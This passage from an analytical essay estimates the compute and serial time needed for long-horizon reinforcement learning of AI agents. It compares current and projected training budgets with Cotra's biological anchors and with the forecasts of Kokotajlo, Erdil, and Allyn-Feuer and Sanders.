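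These results show that extra steps are wasteful on tasks that don't need them. Successful attempts at AppWorld tasks took 18 steps on average midway through training, which helps explain why agents gained little from more than 30. The results don't show that an agent could learn a 10,000-step task from 30-step attempts. The method also works less well when successes are rare, because it uses successful attempts to set the step limit. A starting success rate of 2% was enough here, but a model might start much lower on a six-month negotiation.

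### Practice against other models

The agents in these experiments did not train against other learning agents. Language models should make such training easier in one respect, because they can play the other agents' roles. A developer could use one model to play a manufacturer, its supplier and the supplier's bank, and all three would start with some ability to bargain as people do.

The following is a rough illustration of the compute. Suppose each side of the supply negotiation takes 10,000 steps and writes or reads 1,000 tokens at each one. With 100 billion parameters and 8 FLOP per parameter per token, one negotiation takes:

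2 sides × 10⁷ tokens × 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP = 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

If the developer builds 10,000 different negotiations and the agents attempt each one 64 times, training takes about 10²⁵ FLOP, half of GPT-4's total. This is about 500 times the 2 × 10²² FLOP in the first section's invented example, even though the agents complete fewer negotiations. Pretraining can reduce the number of attempts, but each attempt takes more compute because a language model processes many tokens at each step, while the earlier agent made only one forward pass.

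At 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each, about 6 × 10¹⁸ negotiations would use up 10³⁸ FLOP. Cotra's long-horizon scenario doesn't require that many, because it assumes a much larger network that needs far more compute for each year of experience. But 640,000 negotiations might be far too few. No one has published the number a language model would need, which is the most important input in the calculation.

A reader of Redwood Research's post asked whether an agent that has to do a month's work would need training environments that last a month. A simulation can skip the time when nothing happens. If the two sides take turns and each generates 100 tokens per second, the six-month negotiation lasts about 56 hours. However, Cheng and Zhang's runs used 200 updates, which would take 15 months if each update had to wait for a new set of complete negotiations.

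Developers can reduce the wait by updating the network while attempts are still under way. Khatri and colleagues got their best results when training could run up to eight updates ahead of the model generating the attempts. With the same overlap, the 200 updates would take about two months. But they tested this on short mathematics problems, and in a negotiation the opponent would also be changing.

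The same reader doubted that AI could simulate real people and workplaces in enough detail. Pretraining gives the simulated supplier human-like habits, but if both sides learn only from their success against each other, they may drift away from them. Human records or occasional negotiations with real people could show whether this was happening.

### What existing models can already do

Language models are no longer poor at software tasks that take people hours, so training from scratch on long episodes can't be the only way to learn long tasks. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, which is more than 270 times as long.

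It isn't clear whether training compute grew in proportion. An outside estimate puts GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but Anthropic does not publish its training compute, so there is no matching figure for Claude Mythos Preview. Proportional growth would put Mythos Preview at about 5.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is possible in principle, since the 200,000 GPUs that Ord says xAI used for Grok 4 would perform about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each.

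The results are harder to reconcile with the highest estimates. Cotra's formula gives 2.3 × 10³⁴ FLOP for a brain-sized model with an effective horizon of one hour, more than six orders of magnitude above what those GPUs could do in a year. The results show that a model can learn to do many hours' worth of software work with vastly less compute, but they don't refute her estimate, which was for a transformative system.

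There is also some evidence that AI systems have social skill. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that they were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. This is strong evidence that AI can influence people without anything like the compute evolution used. But deciding whether to donate is much simpler than agreeing on a supply contract, and the study does not show that an AI system could keep a supplier's trust for months or adjust as the supplier learned its tactics.

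The longest time horizons are also uncertain. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using, so the figure for Claude Mythos Preview shows only that the model had reached the limit of the test. Naam infers a time horizon of only about 15 minutes from OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. His figure is for an 80% success rate, which always gives a shorter time than a 50% rate, but the gap from METR's figure is still large.

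Even if models could reliably complete 16-hour tasks, a six-month project would be more than 60 times as long, at about 1,000 working hours for one person. It may also depend on other people whose plans change in the meantime. If training on short tasks continues to carry over to longer ones, models could learn to complete such projects without ever practising a whole one. The software results make this more plausible than it was in 2020, but they come from tasks where a model can check much of its work as it goes.

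## Compute budgets now and in the coming decade

The compute a developer could put into long-horizon RL depends on how many chips it can get, how long it can run them, and how much of their time it diverts from pretraining and serving paying customers. The leading companies publish little about this, so outsiders have to estimate it.

### The largest training runs

OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. xAI's 2025 model, Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most of any training run known to Epoch AI as of September 2026.

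Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) estimates that training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, took nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, almost 50 times as much as GPT-4.

Reports about the hardware allow a rough check of the published estimate. According to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), OpenAI trained Astra on 100,000 graphics chips for 90 to 120 days, at an operating cost of $500 million to $1 billion. Nvidia's recent chips peak at about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each but can't sustain that in training, partly because they have to wait for data. If Astra used such chips and they sustained 40% of their peak, a reasonable assumption for pretraining, the run took between 1.6 × 10²⁷ and 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is about twice the published estimate, which is good agreement for such a crude method.

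RL accounts for only part of these totals. Its share was small for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. If xAI's chart is accurate, RL made up about half of Grok 4's total, or about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. No comparable figure appears to be available for the leading models of 2026. A developer would also have to divide its RL compute among long negotiations, coding and mathematics.

### From electricity to FLOP

A data centre is harder to hide than a training run. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers estimate a site's power from satellite images of the cooling equipment, and check the result against permits and company documents. Power can then be converted into a compute budget:

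FLOP = (site power ÷ power per chip) × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips sustain.

Colossus 2, in Memphis, belongs to SpaceXAI, the current name of xAI. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) gives the site 946 megawatts of IT power, which covers the computing hardware but not the cooling. The company's stock market filing lists about 440,000 Nvidia chips, so each chip accounts for about 2,150 watts, including its share of the servers and network. The site's peak speed is 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, or 5 × 10¹⁵ per chip. Over 100 days at 40% utilisation, it could perform:

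(946 × 10⁶ W ÷ 2,150 W) × 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ s ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is about 15 times Grok 4's total.

The power of the chip alone is too low a figure for this calculation, because servers and networking raise the power per chip by a factor of about 1.74, according to Epoch's figures for one Nvidia design. Press reports often give the power of the whole facility, which is typically another 20% to 40% higher than the power of the IT equipment because of cooling and other overheads.

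The power estimate is fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It also ranks Colossus 2 second by power, behind a site in New Carlisle that Amazon built for Anthropic, with 1,037 megawatts. But Colossus 2 has more computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, because its chips do more operations per watt.

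Utilisation and numerical precision matter more. The peak speed is for 8-bit numbers, which Epoch believes most frontier training runs use. A 16-bit number can hold more digits, as Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* explains, but chips process 16-bit numbers about half as fast, so a 16-bit run would get only 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. RL on agents also tends to leave chips idle while they wait for the environment. At 10% utilisation, the 8-bit total would fall to 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the small AppWorld runs in the previous section achieved far less than 10%. A single training run is unlikely to get the whole site, because Anthropic and the coding company Cursor use it too.

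The world's total supply of AI chips sets a ceiling on current budgets. Epoch's *Largest AI Data Center* puts sales through 2025 at the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022 that peaks at just under 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, those chips would perform about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, for research, training and customers together. That share comes to between 5 × 10²⁸ and 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year, so OpenAI could not have reached 10²⁹ FLOP in a year even by using all its compute to train one model.

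Peak FLOP/s is also a poor guide to how many episodes a chip can generate. An agent six weeks into a negotiation has a long transcript, and the chip must fetch stored data about that transcript from memory for every new token. Generation speed can therefore depend more on how fast the chip reads memory than on how fast it does arithmetic.

Epoch's index for this kind of work models requests with 262,000 tokens of earlier context already stored and about 1,000 new tokens to process. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that world capacity by this measure grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. The budget for long episodes may therefore have grown faster than FLOP totals suggest.

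Some of this growth won't repeat. An Nvidia GB300 chip has eight times the modelled capacity of the older H200, but the next step, to the Vera Rubin platform, increases capacity by a factor of only about 2.2. In a test with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 also reached only about half the predicted throughput.

### How long fivefold growth can last

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. At that rate, compute increases tenfold every 17 months. If the trend continues from 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026, it will reach 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 and 10³⁴ FLOP in 2036.

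Growth over the next two years looks feasible because companies are already building the sites. Infobae reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects OpenAI's next large run to use 400,000 chips, four times as many as Astra. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and projects that Meta's Hyperion site will reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s at the start of 2028. In 100 days at 40% utilisation, Hyperion could perform 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the amount that fivefold growth from Astra would reach by late 2028.

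In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) similarly projected that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would be able to complete over 225 runs of that size per month by the end of 2027, using 16-bit numbers. That is about 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days.

The trend becomes much harder to sustain by 2030. The energy efficiency of AI supercomputers improves by about 34% a year, according to Heffernan in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*. If efficiency keeps improving at that rate from the level of Colossus 2, a run of 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP lasting a full year would need about 6.6 gigawatts. The largest site Epoch tracks, Fairwater Wisconsin, should have 2.26 gigawatts when complete in 2028, so the run would need about three such sites. At Epoch's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the hardware and buildings would cost about $250 billion.

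Such a run is still possible, since developers can split training between sites, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. Internazionale reports a forecast that training the largest models in 2030 will use about as much power as New York does now, which is roughly the scale of such a run.

Developers plan to build a lot of data-centre capacity but may not finish all of it. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 announced projects of over 100 megawatts, the largest of which would run on their own off-grid power plants. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026), from a group critical of the build-out, identifies 177 gigawatts of gas power planned for data centres' own use. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, describes protests over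 pollution, water and electricity prices, as well as investors' worries that companies are spending faster than they can profit.

As a share of the economy, AI capital spending in 2026 alone will exceed what the United States spent on its railways over a decade, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Construction Physics. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, mentions a $750 billion compute bill in Anthropic's draft S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public.

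Part of the past growth in training compute also came from longer runs, which developers will soon be unable to extend much further. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* projects that frontier runs will last a full year by around 2029, with a 90% interval of 2026 to 2036. Epoch considers runs longer than a year unlikely under current conditions. A developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms, so a run that takes several years risks being out of date before it ends.

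Training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year. If they stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, the yearly growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. Epoch AI expects that this could slow the growth of compute after 2027, unless developers add chips faster.

The compute used in the largest runs cannot keep growing at the recent rate for decades. At that rate, the largest run would reach 10³⁴ FLOP in 2036. Completing it in a year would take about 18 terawatts, around five times the world's current electricity generation, even if energy efficiency kept improving by 34% a year. Computing power per dollar has risen by about 49% a year since 2023, so the cost of the largest run grows about 3.4-fold a year. Starting from Astra's $500 million to $1 billion, the cost would reach $90 trillion to $180 trillion in 2036, which is around the size of the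 world economy or larger. By 2046, the same trend would reach 10⁴¹ FLOP, the total in Cotra's evolution anchor. Even with the same efficiency gains, that run would use more than 50 times the energy that the Earth receives from the sun in a year.

Chip supply also limits compute budgets. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*), while the largest training run has grown fivefold a year and so takes a growing share of it. Astra used about 0.2% of the computation that all the chips sold through 2025 could do in a year. If both growth rates continue, in about 15 years one run would need every AI chip on Earth for a year. That would happen in nine years if capacity instead grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which quarterly additions have grown since 2024 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026,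 *The Epoch Brief*).

Training compute would keep growing after spending levelled off, but much more slowly. With fixed spending and a 49% yearly improvement in computing power per dollar, a tenfold increase takes almost six years instead of 17 months. Chip designers may be unable to sustain even that rate over several decades.

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, estimates how much compute the whole world might be able to buy in 20 years. He assumes that a dollar will buy 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and that the world will spend $10 trillion a year on data centre compute, which he calls generous. That would buy 10²⁶ FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10³³ FLOP a year. Extending the fivefold trend would put a single training run more than six orders of magnitude above that annual total.

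The budgets compare as follows, with 40% utilisation for the sites and for the world's chips:

| Budget | Time | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Actual run | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| GPT-6 Astra | Actual run | Nearly 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Colossus 2 | 100 days | 7.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Meta Hyperion, as planned for 2028 | 100 days | 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| All AI chips sold through 2025 | 1 year | 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Largest run in 2030 on the fivefold trend | 1 year | 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
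| World spending of $10 trillion a year, on Erdil's assumptions for about 2045 | 1 year | 3 × 10³³ FLOP |

### Better algorithms

Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same result with less compute. Estimates of how fast this happens differ widely, mostly because they measure different things.

Ho and colleagues (2024) found that the compute language models need to predict text with a given accuracy fell about threefold a year. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of general capability fell about sixfold a year. The same month, the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimated that the compute needed to match an ability an earlier model had already shown, which it calls "catch-up" progress, fell 16- to 60-fold a year.

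Catching up is easier than going first because later developers can copy methods that are known to work and train on text written by a stronger model. The first developer to build an agent that can conduct a six-month negotiation will have no such model to learn from. The rate of 16- to 60-fold therefore does not apply to that agent, though it may apply to the ones that later developers build.

Even the lower rates may not apply to long-horizon RL. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* points out that measured progress can differ by an order of magnitude between an easy task, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and a hard one. By that reasoning, a new and difficult kind of training might improve quickly. Cotra saw a reason to expect slower progress, because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark with a clear score but not on a transformative system that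 nobody has built. Such a system may also need separate advances in several areas before the total compute it needs falls by half.

The identity from the first section shows which savings from better pretraining carry over to long-horizon training. If better pretraining lets a 10-billion-parameter model do what used to take 100 billion parameters, every step of every negotiation takes a tenth of the compute. A better starting model also succeeds more often, so it needs fewer attempts. But better pretraining doesn't shorten the negotiation or reveal which of the agent's thousands of messages led to the final price.

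RL methods have also improved. For example, higher numerical precision raised the performance ceiling in experiments by Khatri and colleagues. However, no one seems to have measured a yearly rate of progress for RL on long episodes with other learning agents, and this uncertainty compounds over time. Over ten years, threefold yearly progress would reduce the compute needed by almost five orders of magnitude, while half that rate on a log scale would reduce it by about 2.4.

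The two kinds of growth may also depend on each other. Erdil argues that most important software innovations take large experiments to discover, and that many work only at large scale. If so, slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress, and it would be a mistake to project threefold gains into a period when hardware budgets hardly grow. He also expects a shortage of real-world data to hold back software research, even if AI systems do much more of the thinking.

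Erdil concedes that these arguments "are not very strong". He gives about a 10% chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress will speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubles.

If his doubt is justified, effective compute will grow much more slowly. When training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. If instead spending has levelled off, hardware improves by 49% a year, and algorithmic progress has slowed to 1.5-fold a year, effective compute grows about 2.2-fold a year, or 0.35 orders of magnitude. A gain that takes three years at the first rate takes about ten at the second.

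### Serial time

More money buys more chips, but it doesn't make a simulated year pass much faster, because each event in a negotiation depends on the ones before it and has to be computed in order.

If an episode covers one year and the simulation runs 1,000 times faster than real time, each episode takes about 8.8 hours. If the developer updates the agent 10,000 times, and each update waits for a complete episode played by the latest version, training takes ten years. Running a million episodes in parallel would not shorten this.

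A developer who wants to finish within a year can make only 1,000 such updates. That might be enough to adjust a capable language model, since Cheng and colleagues used 200 in their mathematics run. An agent that has to learn most of its skills from its rewards would probably need far more.

The factor of 1,000 is also optimistic for language models. In the earlier illustration, a six-month negotiation with each side generating 100 tokens per second took about 56 hours to simulate. That is only about 80 times faster than real time, and 10,000 updates would take 64 years. Epoch's index of capacity for running agents is of little use here, because it measures how many requests a chip can handle at once rather than how quickly it finishes each one. Waiting for replies from real people would slow the simulation much more.

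Parallel episodes can still shorten training. They give each update more data, which averages out the luck in individual negotiations, so the agent may need fewer updates. When OpenAI made its batches eight times larger early in the Dota 2 training, learning went about 2.5 times faster. At that rate, an eightfold increase would cut ten years to four, and a second would cut it to 1.6. The two increases together would take about ten times the original compute. Further increases save less time once the batches are large enough that luck no longer matters much, because each update can change the agent only so far before it needs new experience.

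Developers can also start episodes at staggered times, so that some finish every few minutes. To fit 10,000 updates into a year, they would update the agent about every 53 minutes, or ten times during each 8.8-hour episode. The agent would then always be learning from negotiations that an older version of it had begun. This lag of ten updates is slightly longer than the eight in the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, and the supplier's network would also have changed ten times.

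A value function, a network that predicts how an episode will end, could let the agent learn from the first simulated month without waiting for the twelfth. Starting some episodes from saved positions late in the year would also shorten the wait. Both methods work best when the developer already has a good idea of how such years usually turn out. Early in training, predictions about month twelve would be little better than guesses, and correcting them would still require complete episodes, which take 8.8 hours each.

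## The gap in orders of magnitude and the range of outcomes

The gaps below are measured against GPT-6 Astra, the largest run with a published compute estimate, at nearly 10²⁷ FLOP. Using Grok 4 instead would make every gap 0.3 orders of magnitude larger.

Cotra's requirements assume the algorithms of 2020, but OpenAI trained Astra after six more years of research. If algorithms improved threefold a year over that period, training became about 730 times as efficient, which reduces each gap by 2.9 orders of magnitude. That rate comes from models that predict text, though, and may not hold for RL on long episodes. The table therefore gives each gap, in orders of magnitude, with and without the improvement. It treats both evolutionary figures as 2020 requirements, as Cotra did with hers.

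| Route | Training compute | Gap from 10²⁷ FLOP | Gap after six years of better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL starting from a language model | 10²⁵ to 10²⁹ FLOP, possibly far more | None to 2, possibly far more | Not applicable |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ FLOP | 4 | 1.1 |
| Human lineage since the split from other apes | 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 7.3 | 4.4 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 7.5 | 4.6 |
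| Long horizon | 10³⁸ FLOP | 11 | 8.1 |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 14 | 11.1 |

The medians for the three horizon classes come from Cotra's draft. Some summaries, including one by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, give rounded medians, which would make the gaps in the third column 5, 7 and 10.

The range for language models comes from two illustrations given earlier, not from measurements. The low end is the compute for 640,000 simulated supply negotiations. The high end assumes that 10²⁵ FLOP of RL brings an agent to a 20% success rate, and that the agent then improves as slowly as OpenAI's o1 did in Ord's charts. At 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per negotiation, a run the size of Astra could simulate about 60 million negotiations. No one knows whether a language model would need a thousandth of that number or a thousand times as many, and it might stop improving before it became useful.

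### From orders of magnitude to years

How long a gap lasts depends on how fast effective compute grows. Three assumptions cover most of the disagreement.

In the fastest scenario, the recent 15-fold yearly growth continues, with training compute growing fivefold and algorithms improving threefold. In the second, growth continues at that rate until late 2030, then falls to 2.2-fold a year because spending has levelled off and algorithmic progress has slowed. In the third, long-horizon RL gets no benefit from better algorithms, before or after 2026. Training compute grows fivefold a year until late 2030, then 49% a year, solely because chips get cheaper.

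The slowdown may come around 2030, because by then the leading labs could have little of the world's compute left to gain from others. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share. If they started at 20% and grew a third faster than the total each year, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips.

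| Route | 15-fold growth throughout | 15-fold until 2030, then 2.2-fold | No help from algorithms, slower after 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1 year | 1 year | 11 years |
| Human lineage | 4 years | 4 years | 30 years |
| Medium horizon | 4 years | 4 years | 31 years |
| Long horizon | 7 years | 14 years | 51 years |
| All of evolution | 9 years | 22 years | 69 years |

Some of these entries are not credible as forecasts. To match evolution within nine years, developers would need a run of about 4 × 10³³ FLOP, which would take more than twice the world's current electricity generation even with better chips. After 51 years of 34% yearly gains, chips would be about three million times as energy-efficient as those in Colossus 2. That is roughly the most the Landauer limit allows at room temperature, if each FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 bit erasures. The 69-year figure would require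 chips much more efficient than the limit allows.

The 14-year figure for the long horizon looks more feasible, since the run would use only about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. But algorithms for a kind of training that hardly anyone has tried would have to be around three million times as efficient as in 2020. Even a developer with enough compute might wait years for simulated negotiations to finish.

### Combining the uncertainties

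Each of these requirements is a product of several uncertain numbers. Suppose three of them, such as the compute per step, the steps per episode and the number of episodes, are each uncertain by two orders of magnitude either way. If the errors are independent, some will be too high when others are too low. The combined uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squares:

√(2² + 2² + 2²) ≈ 3.5 orders of magnitude either way

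If all three err in the same direction, the errors add up to 6. If the errors are only partly correlated, the total is √(12 + 24ρ), where ρ is the correlation between each pair. A correlation of 0.5 gives 4.9.

An error of 3.5 orders of magnitude in the compute requirement changes the date when budgets reach it by three years if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, by ten years if it grows 2.2-fold, and by twenty if growth comes only from cheaper chips. An accurate estimate of the requirement therefore matters more to people who expect growth to slow.

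Errors in several of these factors are probably correlated. If what a model learns on short tasks transfers poorly to long ones, the developer needs longer episodes and also more of them, because the model succeeds less often. The simulated suppliers may also have to be better, since a model that starts with little social skill must learn it from them.

Cotra's formula uses the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s twice, to set the compute per subjective second and to set the number of parameters. An error of two orders of magnitude in that estimate therefore becomes an error of 3.6 orders of magnitude in the result. On the budget side, if Erdil is right that researchers need large experiments to find better algorithms, a shortage of chips would slow algorithmic progress as well as growth in compute.

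Some errors offset each other. A larger network takes more compute per step but may need fewer episodes, as Llama 4 Scout did in the experiments by Khatri and colleagues. An estimate based on too small a network may therefore include too many episodes.

Cotra's forecast shows how this can go wrong. Her largest error was on algorithmic progress, but *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also finds smaller errors that all happened to point the same way. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which added the effect of AI speeding up its own development, had a median of 2043, which moves to 2030 with Epoch AI's later growth figures. Marius Hobbhahn had already objected that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for key growth rates instead of ranges.

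### The input that would settle most

Epoch AI notes that Cotra named the effective horizon as her largest source of uncertainty, and the table supports this. The short-horizon and long-horizon medians are seven orders of magnitude apart, or 3.5 either side of the midpoint. Adding this in quadrature to two other independent factors, each uncertain by 2 orders of magnitude, gives a total uncertainty of 4.5. Knowing the horizon exactly would cut the total to 2.8, while knowing one of the other two factors exactly would only cut it to 4.

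For a developer who starts from a language model, the corresponding unknown is how many complete long episodes the model needs after training on short ones. To measure this without running a six-month negotiation, researchers could train the same model on simulated negotiations lasting a day, a week and a month, and record how the number of attempts needed to reach a given success rate changes with length.

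Suppose, for illustration, that learning the one-day version takes 10²³ FLOP. Six months is about 180 times as long. If the number of attempts needed to learn the task stays the same, the six-month version takes 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and if attempts rise in proportion to length, it takes 3 × 10²⁷. If attempts double with every ten days added, it takes about 5 × 10³⁰, and if they double every five days, about 10³⁶. No one seems to have published a measurement of how attempts grow with length for negotiation or anything much like it, so most of the disagreement about the size of the gap is about which of these growth rates to expect.

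### Kokotajlo's trillionfold computers

Soon after Cotra's report, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, imagined that every computer had become a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match, and asked whether anyone would then have built transformative AI within five years. DeepMind trained AlphaStar on about 10²³ FLOP, so in this scenario it would have had about 10³⁵.

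Kokotajlo put the chance at 90%, and said his reasoning alone would give 99%. Cotra's distribution implies about 50%, because her median requirement was roughly 10³⁵ FLOP. Kokotajlo calculated that moving from 50% to 80% on this question would make her median date about ten years earlier.

Kokotajlo described five projects that such compute would allow. One of them, OmegaStar, is AlphaStar enlarged by seven orders of magnitude, to about the size of a human brain. He estimated that it would take at most 10³⁰ FLOP to match AlphaStar at StarCraft. Training it for as long on each of the 30,000 games in the Steam online store would take around 10³⁴ FLOP. With the rest of the budget, it could learn to predict text and video and talk to billions of people. He hoped that a network of that size would pick up general skills that carry over between games.

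Some people Kokotajlo consulted worried that RL might not work at this size, because the training signal can fade as it passes back through a very large network. A reviewer complained, more damagingly, that he had described what goes into these projects and left readers to assume that something impressive would come out. Kokotajlo largely conceded that he had not argued for the outcomes, and said he would have liked to. Long-horizon training has a further problem because most of the thirty thousand games, though varied, return a score within minutes or hours, and few involve a rival who remembers a promise broken a year earlier.

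Crystal Nights, named after a short story, would evolve intelligence in a designed world the size of a planet. Developers would seed it with many kinds of simple creatures and run it for up to a billion simulated years. Cotra's figures put copying evolution at 10⁴¹ FLOP, so the project would have to be a million times as efficient to fit the budget. Kokotajlo thought this might be feasible because evolution is such a crude search. The human-lineage figure in the table doesn't apply because it assumes an agent already as capable as an ape. Starting from simple creatures, the rough savings worked out earlier (following only our ancestors' species, using gradients, and testing agents for a week instead of a generation) bring the total down to about 3 × 10³³ FLOP. That would fit the budget only if the developer knew which lineage to follow and could simulate the world with little compute.

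An aerospace engineer objected that simulations are only as good as the experimental data behind them, and that creatures evolved in a poor copy of the world might be useless in the real one. Kokotajlo replied that the physics need not be accurate, only complex in the right ways, since people can play video games whose physics differ from ours. This is a fair answer about physics but a less convincing one about social skill, because the agent eventually has to deal with real people.

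Another critic expected all five projects to run into details that no one can foresee by reasoning alone, and pointed to the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Searching for a working simulation of its nervous system should take about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or $3 worth of compute. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) reported in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* that after a decade of work, simulated worms still couldn't crawl or eat. Kokotajlo answered that worms are unusually hard, because their genes may specify each neuron individually, and that his projects did not have to copy nature. Even so, the researchers simulating the worm plainly did not lack compute.

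After these exchanges, Kokotajlo lowered his answer to 80%. He took off about ten percentage points for the possibility that anything transformative needs long-horizon training. He thought this unlikely because it would have to hold for all five projects, which would amount to a universal law of learning.

If algorithms have improved threefold a year and all of that improvement counts, Astra's training was equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. That covers nearly seven of Kokotajlo's twelve orders of magnitude.

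### Thirty years of practice

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are far more pessimistic. They multiply the probabilities of ten steps and get a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI will do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They give the second step, that AI learns faster than people do, a 40% chance, assuming that researchers have already found the necessary algorithms.

Their reason is more about time than FLOP. People learn complex jobs over 20 to 30 years of practice, in which each attempt depends on the result of the one before. An AI chef that improves its technique after every soufflé can't bake a hundred in sequence any faster than a person can. If the hardware became available shortly before 2043, an AI that learned exactly as well as a person would not finish learning to be a chemist or lawyer until about 2073.

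They suggest that developers could get round this by simulating the work, recording people doing it on a huge scale, or having many agents practise in parallel and update a shared model. Each attempt teaches less in parallel practice, because attempts made at the same time can't draw on each other's results. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt that any of these methods will cover the subtle tasks of a whole economy in time, and add that 40% "may be an overestimate".

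They also argue that practice beats imitation, because self-play produced better game players than even the largest collections of human games. AlphaStar is weak support for this, since it needed human games to get started. Language models are a bigger problem for the argument, because they now do software work that takes people many hours and did not learn it through decades of sequential practice. The argument still has force for skills that leave few records, and for anything that can be learned only by seeing whether a real customer comes back.

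Even if AI were certain to learn faster than people, their joint probability would rise only from 0.4% to 1%. Their lowest probability for any single step, 16%, is for running the AI at under $25 an hour. That figure reflects an estimate of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s for the human brain, at least five orders of magnitude above Cotra's. Accepting that estimate would add at least five orders of magnitude to every gap in the table that starts from the brain's computing power.

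### Brain-scale inference

Erdil's median estimate for the full automation of remote work is about 20 years from April 2025, and he gives a 30% chance of it happening within ten. His argument is about running AI systems, but it also matters for training because long-horizon RL uses most of its compute to generate attempts.

Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic. Erdil puts their advantage at about a thousandfold in translation and less than tenfold in agentic work, such as researching a report online. He expects the advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on tasks that evolution prepared people for. AI that can do all remote work should therefore need at least as much compute as human brains do, and a natural estimate for when it will arrive is when the total compute of the world's AI chips matches that of the world's brains.

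Eight billion brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each come to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s. The AI chips sold through 2025 could perform about 2 × 10²² FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, about 1/400 as much. If capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it will match the brains around the end of 2030, or around the end of 2036 if growth falls to 1.5-fold a year after 2027. Both dates are much sooner than Erdil's median of 20 years, so the inference argument doesn't establish multi-decade timelines by itself.

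His longer estimate also relies on revenue. He values the world's remote work at roughly $20 trillion a year, and calculates that Nvidia's revenue would reach that in seven or eight years if it kept growing exponentially. He expects the growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000. Those companies doubled their revenue every year in the 1990s and have doubled it at most twice since, after inflation.

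Erdil accepts that developers can train an AI worker once and then copy it, and that they will use scarce chips for the most valuable work first, but says that neither effect was visible in the revenue figures. The AI industry earned about $10,000 a year for each H100-equivalent chip, close to world output per person, and this had not risen since ChatGPT appeared.

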